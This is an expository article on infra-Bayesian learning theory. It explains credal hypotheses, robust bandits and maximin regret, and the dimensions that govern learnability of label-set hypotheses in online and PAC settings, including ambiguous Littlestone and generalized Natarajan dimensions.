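# Which infra-Bayesian hypothesis classes are learnable, and how much data they need

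## What it means to learn a hypothesis that is a set of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020. In ordinary learning theory, a probabilistic hypothesis gives one probability distribution for what happens next, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions without specifying which one applies. In both theories, the basic question is which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn and how much data it needs.

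Hypotheses are sets of probabilities because exact hypotheses are usually false. Many guarantees in learning theory assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. This assumption can hold in a game or a simulation. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that it fails for agents in the physical world, because an exact description would need an astronomically large number of states and the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. It can also fail when agents interact. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent that the class does not contain.

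The usual remedy is agnostic learning, which drops the assumption about the environment and requires only that the learner do about as well as the best member of a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts for reward and its actions affect what it sees, these guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

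A partial description is another option, because it can be exactly true and still be simple. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but we can't predict what the driver will do. A car at rest may stay put or pull away, but its acceleration has a maximum. A hypothesis can state those limits without predicting the driver's behavior.

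### Credal sets and the adversary

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the idea with an urn from the Ellsberg paradox. The urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Suppose an observer knows only that between 40 and 60 are red. The observer's credal set then contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

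To value a bet, the observer takes its worst-case expectation, the lowest expected payoff over the credal set $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

By this rule, a bet that pays 100 dollars on red is worth 40 dollars, and so is a bet that pays 100 dollars on black. No single distribution gives both values, since under any one distribution they must add up to 100 dollars. People in experiments show similar caution, usually valuing a bet on an urn of unknown composition below the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each color. Requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality here, because adding mixtures and limit points to a set of distributions doesn't change its worst-case expectations.

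A credal hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to each input or action. It is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set assigned to that round's input or action. This distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if the chance of red always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it also always lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

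In proofs, it helps to imagine an adversary, called "Murphy" in infra-Bayesian writing, who picks the distributions. Kosoy treats Murphy mainly as a metaphor for features of the data source that are hard or impossible to model, rather than as an actual agent.

The simplest credal hypotheses assign each input a label set, which is the set of labels allowed there. Suppose that a car at rest may "stay" or "roll" in the next moment but cannot "jump". The label set {stay, roll} is equivalent to the credal set of all distributions that give "jump" probability zero. Because this credal set includes certainty of staying and certainty of rolling, the worst-case expectation of a payoff is its smallest value on an allowed label. An ordinary probabilistic hypothesis is also a credal hypothesis, one whose credal sets each contain a single distribution.

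### Robust bandits and maximin regret

The standard setting for choosing actions under credal hypotheses is the robust bandit. ("Bandit" is the field's name for a repeated choice among actions, after the slot machine.) The learner knows the class of hypotheses $H$, the reward function $r$ and the horizon $T$, which is the number of rounds. Before play starts, the adversary fixes a true hypothesis $h^*$ in $H$ and keeps it hidden. As Kosoy and Pathak set it out, each round $t$ then has four steps:

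1. The learner picks an action $a_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(a_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(a_t, y_t)$.

The learner never sees $P_t$, let alone the set it came from. The benchmark for its performance is the maximin value, the best expected reward per round that an agent who knows the hypothesis can guarantee against the adversary:

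$$V_h = \max_a \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(a,y)].$$

Maximin regret is the shortfall from this benchmark over the whole run:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, y_t)\right].$$

Suppose that in each round the learner draws from one of two urns and earns 1 for a red ball. The true hypothesis allows a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 in urn A, and between 0.3 and 0.9 in urn B. The maximin value is 0.4, which urn A guarantees. Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is 400, so a learner with an expected total of 380 has a regret of 20. If urn B yields red 90% of the time, a learner who stays with it earns 900 and has a regret of −500. A learner who stays with urn A and earns 400 has zero regret, which also meets the standard.

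Maximin regret is a modest standard. The more familiar one compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because of a known impossibility result that maximin regret avoids: in some families of sequential problems with credal hypotheses, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### How much low regret guarantees

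If the adversary is imaginary, the real environment will often be better for the learner than the worst case, and the learner can then waste the extra reward without incurring regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay that tests the theory on small examples, develops this into an objection. In its informal version, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns. One day the weather improves and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. The agent is now doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, so a low-regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

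Suppose a bad observation gives the learner a loss of 1, and one of its two actions adds a loss of 0.1 with no benefit. Each hypothesis in the class sets an upper bound on the probability of a bad observation, whatever the learner does. Consider a policy that chooses the wasteful action as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks. If the bound is well below 1, the alternation soon breaks by chance, and the policy loses little. If the bound is 1, the adversary could impose a bad observation in every round, for a loss of 1 per round. Alternation gives an average loss of only 0.6 per round, including the waste, so the adversary has no reason to produce it. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis in the class, even though it wastes 0.1 per round forever if the observations happen to alternate.

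A richer class can rule out this kind of mistake, even if it doesn't contain an exact description of the world. In another of the essay's examples, bad observations arrive only on rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by any perfect square above 1), which is about 61% of rounds. Suppose the class includes a partial rule that forbids bad observations on multiples of 4 or 9 and leaves the other rounds unconstrained. Under this rule, an adversary can impose bad observations on at most two thirds of rounds, for an average loss of about 0.67. If the adversary instead produces the square-free pattern, it can trick a badly designed policy into waste on every round, for an average loss of about 0.71. Because this loss is larger, a policy with this weakness has high regret under the partial rule, so a low-regret learner cannot have it.

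In a comment on the essay, Kosoy conceded that a regret bound does not by itself stop the agent from touching the stove, but argued that natural low-regret algorithms behave better than the bound requires. One example is an optimistic algorithm in the style of UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which from time to time selects a hypothesis that is still plausible given the observations and follows the best policy for it. If that policy is itself reasonable, the algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This argument covers only one family of algorithms, and turning it into a general criterion has proved difficult. Kosoy suggested requiring convergence to a policy that remains optimal under a little added noise, but then withdrew the idea because when two hypotheses are both true and one is more detailed than the other, there may be no policy that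 is optimal for both.

Appel and Kosoy also give a partial formal answer. They observe that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. In the urn example, suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that urn A yields red at least 55% of the time, and that this hypothesis is also true. The learner must then earn at least about 0.55 per round instead of 0.4. The guarantee therefore depends on the best true hypothesis in the class, which is a reason to want rich classes, although they are harder to learn.

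### Traps

A class is learnable when a single learner achieves sublinear regret under every hypothesis in it, so that regret per round, $R_T/T$, tends to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. *Performance guarantees* gives an example of an unlearnable class with only two environments. In one, choosing action A in the first round leads to the highest reward in every later round, and choosing B leads to the lowest. In the other, the effects of A and B are swapped. The learner can't undo its first choice, so no learner achieves sublinear regret in both environments.

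Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the learner picks A with probability $p$. Its regret is about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and about $pT$ in the second. One of these is at least $T/2$, whatever $p$ is. An ordinary environment is a credal hypothesis with one distribution in each set, so credal classes have the same problem. We can't detect the problem with any measure of a class's size, because this class has only two members.

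Robust bandits exclude traps because the credal set attached to an action is the same in every round. With finitely many actions, every class of robust bandits is learnable. The essay shows that a learner can succeed by playing the action with the best average so far and trying the others ever more rarely. The protocol also covers tasks with many steps if the world resets between episodes, where an "action" is a complete plan for one episode. The open questions in this setting are how fast a learner can learn and what happens when there are infinitely many actions.

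### The classical results to match

For ordinary yes/no hypotheses, a single number computed from the class determines whether it is learnable and roughly how much data it needs. When examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that number is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. The class is learnable in this setting exactly when $d$ is finite. In the realizable case, a learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples to bring its error rate below $\varepsilon$, plus a term that depends on the required confidence.

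In online prediction, inputs arrive one at a time in any order, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, the depth of the largest complete tree of inputs on which an adversary can force a mistake in every round. In the realizable case, it equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

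A class with infinitely many hypotheses can have a small VC dimension. Suppose the inputs are the numbers between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis answers "yes" at or above some threshold $\theta$ and "no" below it. The class can label any single input either way, but given two inputs, no hypothesis in the class answers "yes" to the smaller and "no" to the larger. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

Learning from independent examples is correspondingly easy. The learner can place its threshold at the smallest "yes" example it has seen. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $n$ examples fell in a region of probability at least $\varepsilon$ just above $\theta$, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. About 300 examples are enough for an error below 1% with 95% confidence.

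The same class cannot be learned online. The adversary starts with the input 1/2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the correct label was "yes", the threshold is at or below 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If it was "no", the next input is 3/4. The adversary can keep halving the remaining interval forever, and some threshold always fits all the answers so far. The learner errs in every round, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. This is possible because the thresholds can be arbitrarily precise. If there were only 1,024 distinct threshold functions, the learner could predict by majority vote among those not yet refuted. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make at most ten mistakes.

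Unlike the classical theory, a counterpart for credal hypotheses has to allow for an adversary that may never use some of the distributions available to it. No amount of data is then guaranteed to reveal the true credal set. Success therefore has to mean predicting or acting about as well as one could if one knew the hypothesis, and the right measure of a class depends on how one makes that precise. Kosoy has since defined such a measure, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, for label sets in online prediction.

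### What the 2023 agenda asks

Kosoy laid out the open problems in a 2023 research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Kosoy says a learnability theory would establish which facts an agent can learn and how fast it learns them. Direction 3 of the agenda concerns infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, and its four items start from the results on robust bandits, which were then called imprecise bandits.

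Direction 3.1 is to extend those results to full reinforcement learning, in which actions have lasting effects. Direction 3.2, the closest to a request for a dimension, is to find an infra-Bayesian analogue of Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's "eluder" dimension, which measures roughly how long a learner can keep encountering actions whose rewards it cannot infer from earlier observations. A later edit reads, "We did even better, namely, created infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory." Appel and Kosoy published that theory in 2025. It uses a different quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures the trade-off between the regret an action risks and the information it yields.

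Direction 3.3 concerns the computational complexity of learning in robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak have partly answered it by giving a polynomial-time learner for one special case and proving that several slight generalizations are NP-hard. Direction 3.4 is to study the problem with beliefs that are not crisp, meaning that they are not plain credal sets. These more general infra-Bayesian beliefs combine a probabilistic component with an offset term (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Elsewhere in the agenda, Kosoy uses non-crisp beliefs to recast agnostic guarantees in infra-Bayesian form.

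Kosoy mentions VC and Littlestone dimension under Direction 11, which is about ordinary reinforcement learning. They are listed with the Natarajan dimension, which applies to problems with more than two labels, as examples of the kind of dimension reinforcement learning lacks, one with matching upper and lower bounds. In a later edit, Kosoy credits Dylan Foster and colleagues, who introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, with significant progress on this. The four items under Direction 3 do not include finding a VC or Littlestone dimension for credal hypotheses, and all four concern agents that act for reward, not learners that only predict.

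## A counterpart of Littlestone dimension for online prediction

In a robust bandit, what counts as learning depends on the maximin value, which depends on the reward function. In *paper ambiguous online learning*, a post introducing the paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy suggests that building a partial model of the world step by step should depend much less on reward. The paper therefore leaves reward out. Each hypothesis maps inputs to sets of labels, and the learner tries to predict a set that is neither too small nor too large.

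Kosoy assumes a finite set $Y$ of labels and a class $H$ that contains the true hypothesis $h^*$. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary shows the learner an input $x$.
2. The learner predicts a set of labels $\alpha$.
3. The adversary reveals a label $y$ from the true label set $h^*(x)$.
4. The prediction is correct if $y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x)$, and otherwise it is a mistake.

Suppose the true label set for a car at rest is {stay, roll}. If the learner predicts {stay} and the car rolls, the prediction was too narrow, which Kosoy calls an overconfidence mistake. If the learner predicts {stay, roll, jump}, it makes an underconfidence mistake whatever the car does next, because the car cannot jump.

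The learner notices every overconfidence mistake, because the label it sees lies outside its prediction. It gets no such signal after an underconfidence mistake, since a car that didn't jump this time might still be able to.

A prediction can be correct without equaling the true label set, which the data may never reveal. If the car never moves, predicting {stay} is correct every time.

### The ambiguous shattered tree

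Littlestone dimension comes from a tree that encodes an adversary's strategy, and so does Kosoy's counterpart. An ambiguous shattered tree is built as follows:

- Each branching point carries an input.
- Each edge leading down from a branching point carries a different label, and one of these edges is the default.
- Each leaf carries a hypothesis from the class that allows every label on the path to that leaf.

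The adversary starts at the root and shows the learner the input there. If the prediction leaves out the label on some edge, the adversary reveals that label and follows that edge, and the learner has made an overconfidence mistake. If the prediction includes the labels on all the edges, the adversary follows the default edge. The learner has then made an underconfidence mistake if the hypothesis at the final leaf forbids one of those labels. The leaf's hypothesis fits everything the learner saw, so it can be the true hypothesis. Against a deterministic learner, the adversary can work out the whole path and fix the hypothesis before play starts.

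An edge on the path to a leaf is relevant if following it guarantees a mistake. Every non-default edge is relevant, and a default edge is relevant when the leaf's hypothesis forbids a label on another edge from the same branching point. The rank of the tree is the smallest number of relevant edges on any path from the root to a leaf. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension, $\mathrm{AL}(H)$, is the largest rank of any such tree for the class, or infinity if there is no largest rank. $\mathrm{AL}(H,T)$ is the same quantity for trees with at most $T$ edges on any path.

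Unlike Littlestone's trees, these trees can have paths of different lengths, and the same input can usefully appear several times on one path.

### Why the dimension equals the optimal number of mistakes

Kosoy proves that the best deterministic learner makes exactly $\mathrm{AL}(H,T)$ mistakes over $T$ rounds in the worst case. The adversary's strategy shows that no learner can guarantee fewer, and Kosoy constructs a learner that never makes more.

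In ordinary online prediction, the learner sees each of its mistakes, so it knows how many it has made. Here the number depends on which hypothesis is true. A learner that predicted {stay, roll, jump} made a mistake if cars can't jump, but may have made none if they can. The optimal algorithm therefore keeps a separate count $w(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ that the observations have not refuted. This is the number of mistakes it has made so far if $h$ is true.

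In each round, the algorithm considers every possible prediction and every label that might follow. For each combination, it removes the hypotheses that forbid the label, updates the counts of the rest, and computes the highest total that an adversary could still force. To compute this total, it adds $w(h)$ to the number of relevant edges on the path to each leaf, where $h$ is the leaf's hypothesis. It takes the smallest sum in each tree, then the largest of these values over all trees that fit in the remaining rounds. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest worst case over the possible labels.

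The forcible total starts at $\mathrm{AL}(H,T)$, since all counts are zero, and it never rises. If every prediction had a reply that raised the total, we could join the trees for those replies under a new root. This would give a tree for the current round with a value higher than the current total, which is by definition the largest. When no rounds are left, the forcible total is the highest count among the surviving hypotheses. The true hypothesis always survives, so its count is at most $\mathrm{AL}(H,T)$.

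A randomized learner still makes at least $\mathrm{AL}(H,T)/(|Y|+1)$ mistakes in expectation, so randomizing doesn't change how mistakes grow with $T$.

### Three growth rates

In the version that appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Kosoy uses two dimensions, $\mathrm{AL}(H)$ and $L(H)$, to sort classes by how fast the number of mistakes grows. $L(H)$ is the ordinary Littlestone dimension of the class when each label set counts as a single label. It is the mistake bound for a learner that must name the exact label set and sees that set after each round. $L(H)$ is never larger than $\mathrm{AL}(H)$.

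If $\mathrm{AL}(H)$ is finite, the number of mistakes stays below a constant no matter how many rounds $T$ the game lasts. If $\mathrm{AL}(H)$ is infinite but $L(H)$ is finite, mistakes grow as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If both are infinite, the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

The linear rate follows from Littlestone's tree. When $L(H)$ is infinite, the adversary can always find an input where two different label sets $A$ and $B$ are both still possible, and can make the learner's prediction wrong there. One of the sets, say $A$, contains a label $z$ that $B$ lacks. If the prediction leaves out $z$, the adversary reveals $z$ and commits to $A$. If the prediction includes $z$, the adversary reveals a label from $B$ and commits to $B$.

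The best mistake bound cannot grow at a rate between constant and $\sqrt{T}$, such as $\log T$. Kosoy shows that every tree of rank at least $n^2$ contains a tree of rank at least $n$ with depth at most $n^2$. When $\mathrm{AL}(H)$ is infinite, trees of every rank exist, so the adversary can force $n$ mistakes within $n^2$ rounds, and therefore at least $\lfloor\sqrt{T}\rfloor$ mistakes in $T$ rounds.

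The matching upper bound on the number of mistakes is

$$C \cdot \mathrm{PD}(H)\,\sqrt{L(H)\,T\,\log\big(|\Lambda(H)|\,T\big)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that is the same for all classes, and $\Lambda(H)$ consists of the label sets that the hypotheses use, their intersections, and the full set $Y$. The pivot dimension $\mathrm{PD}(H)$ is the smallest number $d$ such that every set $A$ in $\Lambda(H)$ contains at most $d$ "pivot" labels for which any set in $\Lambda(H)$ containing the pivots contains all of $A$. If the labels are points on a grid and the label sets are boxes, two opposite corners are enough, so the pivot dimension is 2 however many dimensions the grid has. The pivot dimension is never more than the number of labels.

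For a finite class, a weighting scheme achieves a similar bound, with $\log|H|$ in place of $L(H)\log(|\Lambda(H)|\,T)$. The scheme increases the weight of each surviving hypothesis by a fixed factor whenever the learner makes what would be a mistake if that hypothesis were true. This reverses the usual practice of giving less weight to experts that have done badly, because the weights here track the learner's own errors. The learner has to be most careful about hypotheses under which it has already made many mistakes.

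The learner predicts a set of labels. A label is in the set if the hypotheses that allow it hold nearly all of the total weight. If a label outside the set appears, the hypotheses that forbid it drop out, which nearly offsets the growth in the other weights. If the label is in the set, only hypotheses that forbid a pivot can gain weight, and these hold little of the total. The total weight therefore grows slowly, which limits the weight of the true hypothesis and hence the number of mistakes. For infinite classes, the learner applies the same scheme to a finite set of substitutes, each of which simulates the classical optimal learner with up to $L(H)$ corrections.

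The upper bound may be loose when there are many labels. Kosoy constructs classes with $\ell+1$ labels that force roughly $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ell T}$ mistakes, while the upper bound can grow in proportion to $\ell$.

### A class that costs about √T mistakes

Let the inputs be the natural numbers and the labels 0 and 1. For each number $k$, let

$$h_k(x) = \begin{cases}\{1\} & \text{if } x = k,\\ \{0,1\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

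The hypothesis $h_k$ allows either label at every input except $k$, where the label is always 1. A learner that saw the full set of allowed labels after each round could predict {0,1} on every new input and remember what it was shown. It would make only one mistake, at $k$, so $L(H) = 1$. But $\mathrm{AL}(H)$ is infinite, because a learner that sees only one label per round can't tell whether an input that keeps producing 1 is $k$.

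A simple learner makes at most $2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes on this class. Assume for convenience that $\sqrt{T}$ is a whole number. At each input, the learner predicts {0,1} until label 1 has appeared there $\sqrt{T}$ times without a 0, and then predicts {1}. If a 0 ever appears at an input, the learner predicts {0,1} there from then on.

Predicting {0,1} is wrong only at input $k$, where the learner makes that prediction at most $\sqrt{T}$ times before switching. Predicting {1} is wrong only when a 0 appears. The learner can make this second kind of mistake only once per input, and only after $\sqrt{T}$ earlier rounds there. Each one therefore accounts for $\sqrt{T}+1$ rounds, so there are fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ of them. For $T = 10{,}000$, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes in total. Kosoy's general lower bound is 100, so this rule is within a factor of two of the best possible.

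The adversary keeps showing the same input with label 1 as long as the learner predicts {0,1}. When the learner switches to {1}, the adversary reveals a 0 and moves to a new input. The longer the learner waits to switch, the fewer visible mistakes it makes, but the more hidden mistakes it makes if the current input turns out to be $k$.

Swapping the two label sets makes the class easy to learn. Suppose the label is always 1 except at input $k$, where it can be either 0 or 1. The learner predicts {1} everywhere until a 0 appears, which identifies $k$. It makes at most one mistake, and the ambiguous Littlestone dimension is 1.

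Finite classes can also be much harder than in the classical theory. With $n$ inputs and the $n$ hypotheses $h_k$, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension is $n-1$. This is the maximum for any class of $n$ hypotheses, because a learner can always restrict its prediction to the labels that every surviving hypothesis allows. This prediction is never underconfident, and each overconfidence mistake refutes at least one hypothesis. For 1,024 hypotheses, the worst case is 1,023 mistakes, compared with ten for majority voting on ordinary hypotheses. Majority voting loses its guarantee here because an underconfidence mistake may refute no hypotheses.

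### Apple tasting

A similar problem arises in apple tasting, an older variant of online prediction in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For example, an inspector who cuts open only the apples predicted to be rotten (label 1) and ships the rest discovers every good apple wasted this way, but never finds out which shipped apples were rotten.

Kosoy shows that apple tasting is a special case of ambiguous online learning. The reduction replaces each hypothesis's answer of 1 with the label set {1} and its answer of 0 with {0,1}. Shipping a rotten apple corresponds to an underconfidence mistake, and cutting open a good one to an overconfidence mistake. In the ambiguous game, the learner sees a label even after predicting {0,1}, but the adversary can always make that label 1. Both label sets contain 1, so the learner gains no information. For every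 class and every $T$, a deterministic learner's optimal number of mistakes is the same in both games.

The translation explains why both settings have the same three growth rates, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) established for the expected mistakes of randomized learners. The hypotheses $h_k$ correspond to an orchard with exactly one rotten apple, which the inspector may meet repeatedly. *Apple Tasting* also notes that the reversed class, with a single good apple, can be as easy to learn as when the inspector sees every label.

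### Predicting a single label

In the post about the work, Kosoy writes that results on robust reinforcement learning point to a more natural and easier problem, in which the learner predicts one label instead of a set. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study this version. Their motivation is language generation, where a prompt can have many acceptable completions. The learner makes a mistake if its label is outside the true label set. They compare three kinds of feedback:

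- With mistake-unknown feedback, the learner sees one correct label, as in Kosoy's setting.
- With mistake-known feedback, it also finds out whether its own label was correct.
- With set-valued feedback, it sees the whole label set.

Each model has its own dimension, based on a tree with a branch for every label the learner might predict. With set-valued feedback, each path must have a hypothesis that matches all the label sets revealed along it and forbids every prediction on it. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such complete tree. The mistake-known dimension is the same, except that the tree reveals single labels, which the hypothesis must allow. With mistake-unknown feedback, paths can vary in length, and the hypothesis needs to forbid only some of the predictions. The dimension is the largest d for which some tree has at least d wrong predictions on every path. The optimal algorithm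 for this model keeps a mistake count for each hypothesis, as Kosoy's does.

In the mistake-known and set-valued models, the best deterministic learner makes as many mistakes as the dimension, or $T$ if that is smaller. With mistake-unknown feedback, the dimension is still an upper limit on mistakes, and the adversary can force that many given enough rounds. For a finite class, all three dimensions are at most $\log_2|H|$, while Kosoy's can reach $|H|-1$. The learner makes no mistakes on the class of hypotheses $h_k$, because it can always answer 1. Pour and colleagues show that the dimension is zero exactly when, as here, every input has a label that all the hypotheses allow.

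They also study the agnostic case, in which no hypothesis has to be true. Regret is then the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis's label set differs from the true one. With mistake-unknown feedback, regret can grow linearly even for a class of dimension 1 with one input and three hypotheses: {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2}.

To see why, suppose the adversary reveals 1, 2 or 3 at random in each round. The learner's predictions can depend only on these random labels, and some label, say 1, makes up at least a third of them. Let the true set be {1} whenever the adversary reveals 1, and {2,3} otherwise. The hypothesis {2,3} is wrong in a third of the rounds. A learner that predicts 1 exactly a third of the time is wrong in four ninths of them, and one that predicts 1 more often is wrong more often. Regret is therefore at least $T/9$.

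More feedback removes the problem. With mistake-known feedback, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d\,|Y|\,T\log T}$, where $d$ is the dimension for that model. With set-valued feedback, the factor $|Y|$ disappears, and regret for the three-hypothesis class is at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, however long the game lasts. In ordinary agnostic prediction, regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. It can stay constant here because the learner needs only one correct label, while the hypotheses it is compared with have to match the whole set.

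### Open cases

Kosoy's theory covers only the realizable case. The $T/9$ lower bound also applies to learners that predict sets and see one label per round, because any label in a correct set prediction is itself correct. An agnostic version of the theory would therefore need more feedback or a different benchmark.

Kosoy also leaves out infinite label sets, which bring further complications, and hypotheses that give sets of probability distributions (credal sets). Extending the theory to credal sets would require a different way of ruling out hypotheses, because the algorithms for label sets discard a hypothesis as soon as a label it forbids appears. If a hypothesis only restricts the chance of red to between 0.4 and 0.6, both colors are always possible, so no finite sequence of draws can strictly contradict it.

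## A counterpart of VC dimension for independent examples

In online prediction, an adversary may choose the inputs. Kosoy left open the offline version, in which the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in VC theory. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues have since solved a closely related problem in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard name for learning from independent examples. Their hypotheses also assign label sets to inputs, but the learner only has to name one allowed label. This suits tasks where any correct answer will do, such as proving a theorem or finding a winning move in chess.

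The true hypothesis $h^*$ allows between one and $\ell$ labels at each input. After training, the learner commits to a predictor $g$, which gives one label per input. Its error is the probability that $g(x)$ lies outside $h^*(x)$ for a new input $x$. A class is learnable if some finite number of examples brings the error below any desired $\varepsilon$, with any desired confidence, whatever the true hypothesis and the distribution of inputs. The paper compares three kinds of feedback on the training inputs:

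- With full-set feedback, the learner sees the whole label set.
- With yes/no feedback, it proposes a label and finds out only whether that label is allowed.
- With demonstrations, it sees one allowed label, which a "demonstrator" draws from a distribution that can depend on the input.

Demonstrations come closest to credal hypotheses. The demonstrator secretly picks one of the distributions that the label set allows. It may never show some of the allowed labels, and the learner must still succeed. But the demonstrator is weaker than the adversary in a robust bandit, because it must choose a distribution for each input in advance and cannot react to the learner. Hanneke and colleagues have in mind data such as human-written proofs and programs, which show one correct answer and leave the others unknown. They do not present their work as infra-Bayesian.

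### A dimension for label sets

Pour and colleagues had already used their online theory to derive a sufficient condition for learning with full-set feedback. If their online dimension $d$ for this feedback is finite, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic terms. The condition is not necessary, since threshold functions have an infinite online dimension but are easy to learn from independent examples.

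For ordinary hypotheses with finitely many labels, the right measure is the Natarajan dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose two different labels per input so that, for every way of selecting one of the two at each input, some hypothesis in the class gives the selected labels. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension.

Treating each label set as a single label and using the same definition would make some easy classes look hard. Suppose a class allows {1,2} or {1,3} at each of infinitely many inputs, in every possible combination. Its Natarajan dimension would be infinite, but a learner that always answers 1 is never wrong. Label sets cause difficulty only when they have no label in common.

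The generalized Natarajan dimension takes this into account. It is the largest number $n$ of inputs for which there are families of label sets $\mathcal{A}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{A}_n$, one per input, such that:

- no label belongs to every set in a family, and
- for every choice of one set from each family, some hypothesis in the class assigns exactly those sets to the $n$ inputs.

When $\ell = 1$, every set contains a single label, so a family of sets has no common label exactly when at least two of the sets differ. The definition then reduces to the ordinary Natarajan dimension. For the class with {1,2} and {1,3}, the generalized dimension is zero because every set contains 1.

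With finitely many labels, a class is learnable exactly when its generalized Natarajan dimension $d$ is finite, whether the learner gets full sets or yes/no feedback. Learning from full sets takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for yes/no feedback is larger by a factor equal to the number of labels, because the learner proposes labels at random and rarely tests the one it needs to know about.

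To see why an infinite dimension rules out learning, suppose nature picks the label set at each input at random from that input's family. Every answer is missing from at least one set in the family, and a family never needs more than $\ell+1$ sets, as shown below. So at an input the learner hasn't seen, any answer is wrong with probability at least $1/(\ell+1)$.

When the dimension is finite, a method similar to majority voting works. Suppose the learner knows a pool of $n$ inputs in advance and predicts their labels one at a time, seeing the label set after each prediction. It counts the groups of inputs and families for which the hypotheses not yet ruled out still realize every combination. For each label set that might come next, it calculates what fraction of this count would remain. The sets that would leave more than a fraction $\ell/(\ell+1)$ always share a label, and the learner predicts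 that label. Each mistake therefore shrinks the count by a constant factor. The count starts at no more than a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$, so the number of mistakes grows only like $d \log n$. To handle independent examples, the learner inserts the test input at a random place among the training inputs, which makes its chance of error the number of mistakes divided by $n$.

### Why demonstrations can fail

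A finite dimension does not guarantee that a class can be learned from demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a class whose inputs are the natural numbers and whose labels are 1, 2 and 3. For every way of assigning a 2 or a 3 to each input, the class contains a hypothesis that allows both 1 and the assigned label. One further hypothesis, $g$, allows exactly 2 and 3 on every input.

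One full-set example is enough to learn this class. If the set contains 1, the learner answers 1 from then on. If the set is {2,3}, the true hypothesis is $g$, and the learner can always answer 2. One yes/no question about label 1 works equally well. The generalized Natarajan dimension of the class is 1.

Now suppose that the demonstrator never shows label 1, and instead shows 2 or 3 at each input according to a fair coin flip. These demonstrations are consistent with both $g$ and the hypothesis that allows 1 and the coin's label. Let $g$ be true with probability 1/3 and the other hypothesis with probability 2/3. At an input the learner hasn't seen, the answer 1 is wrong if $g$ is true, which has probability 1/3. The answer 2 is wrong if the other hypothesis is true and the coin chose 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. By symmetry, the answer 3 is also wrong with probability 1/3.

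Any fixed number of demonstrations is too few if there are enough inputs. With $n$ equally likely inputs and $m$ demonstrations, the expected error is at least $\tfrac13(1-1/n)^m$. For a million inputs and 1,000 demonstrations, this lower bound is about 33%.

### Intersections of hypotheses

The difficulty appears when we intersect hypotheses, keeping at each input only the labels that all of them allow. Intersecting $g$ with one of the other hypotheses leaves a single label, 2 or 3, at each input. Every assignment of 2s and 3s arises this way, so the class of intersections has infinite dimension.

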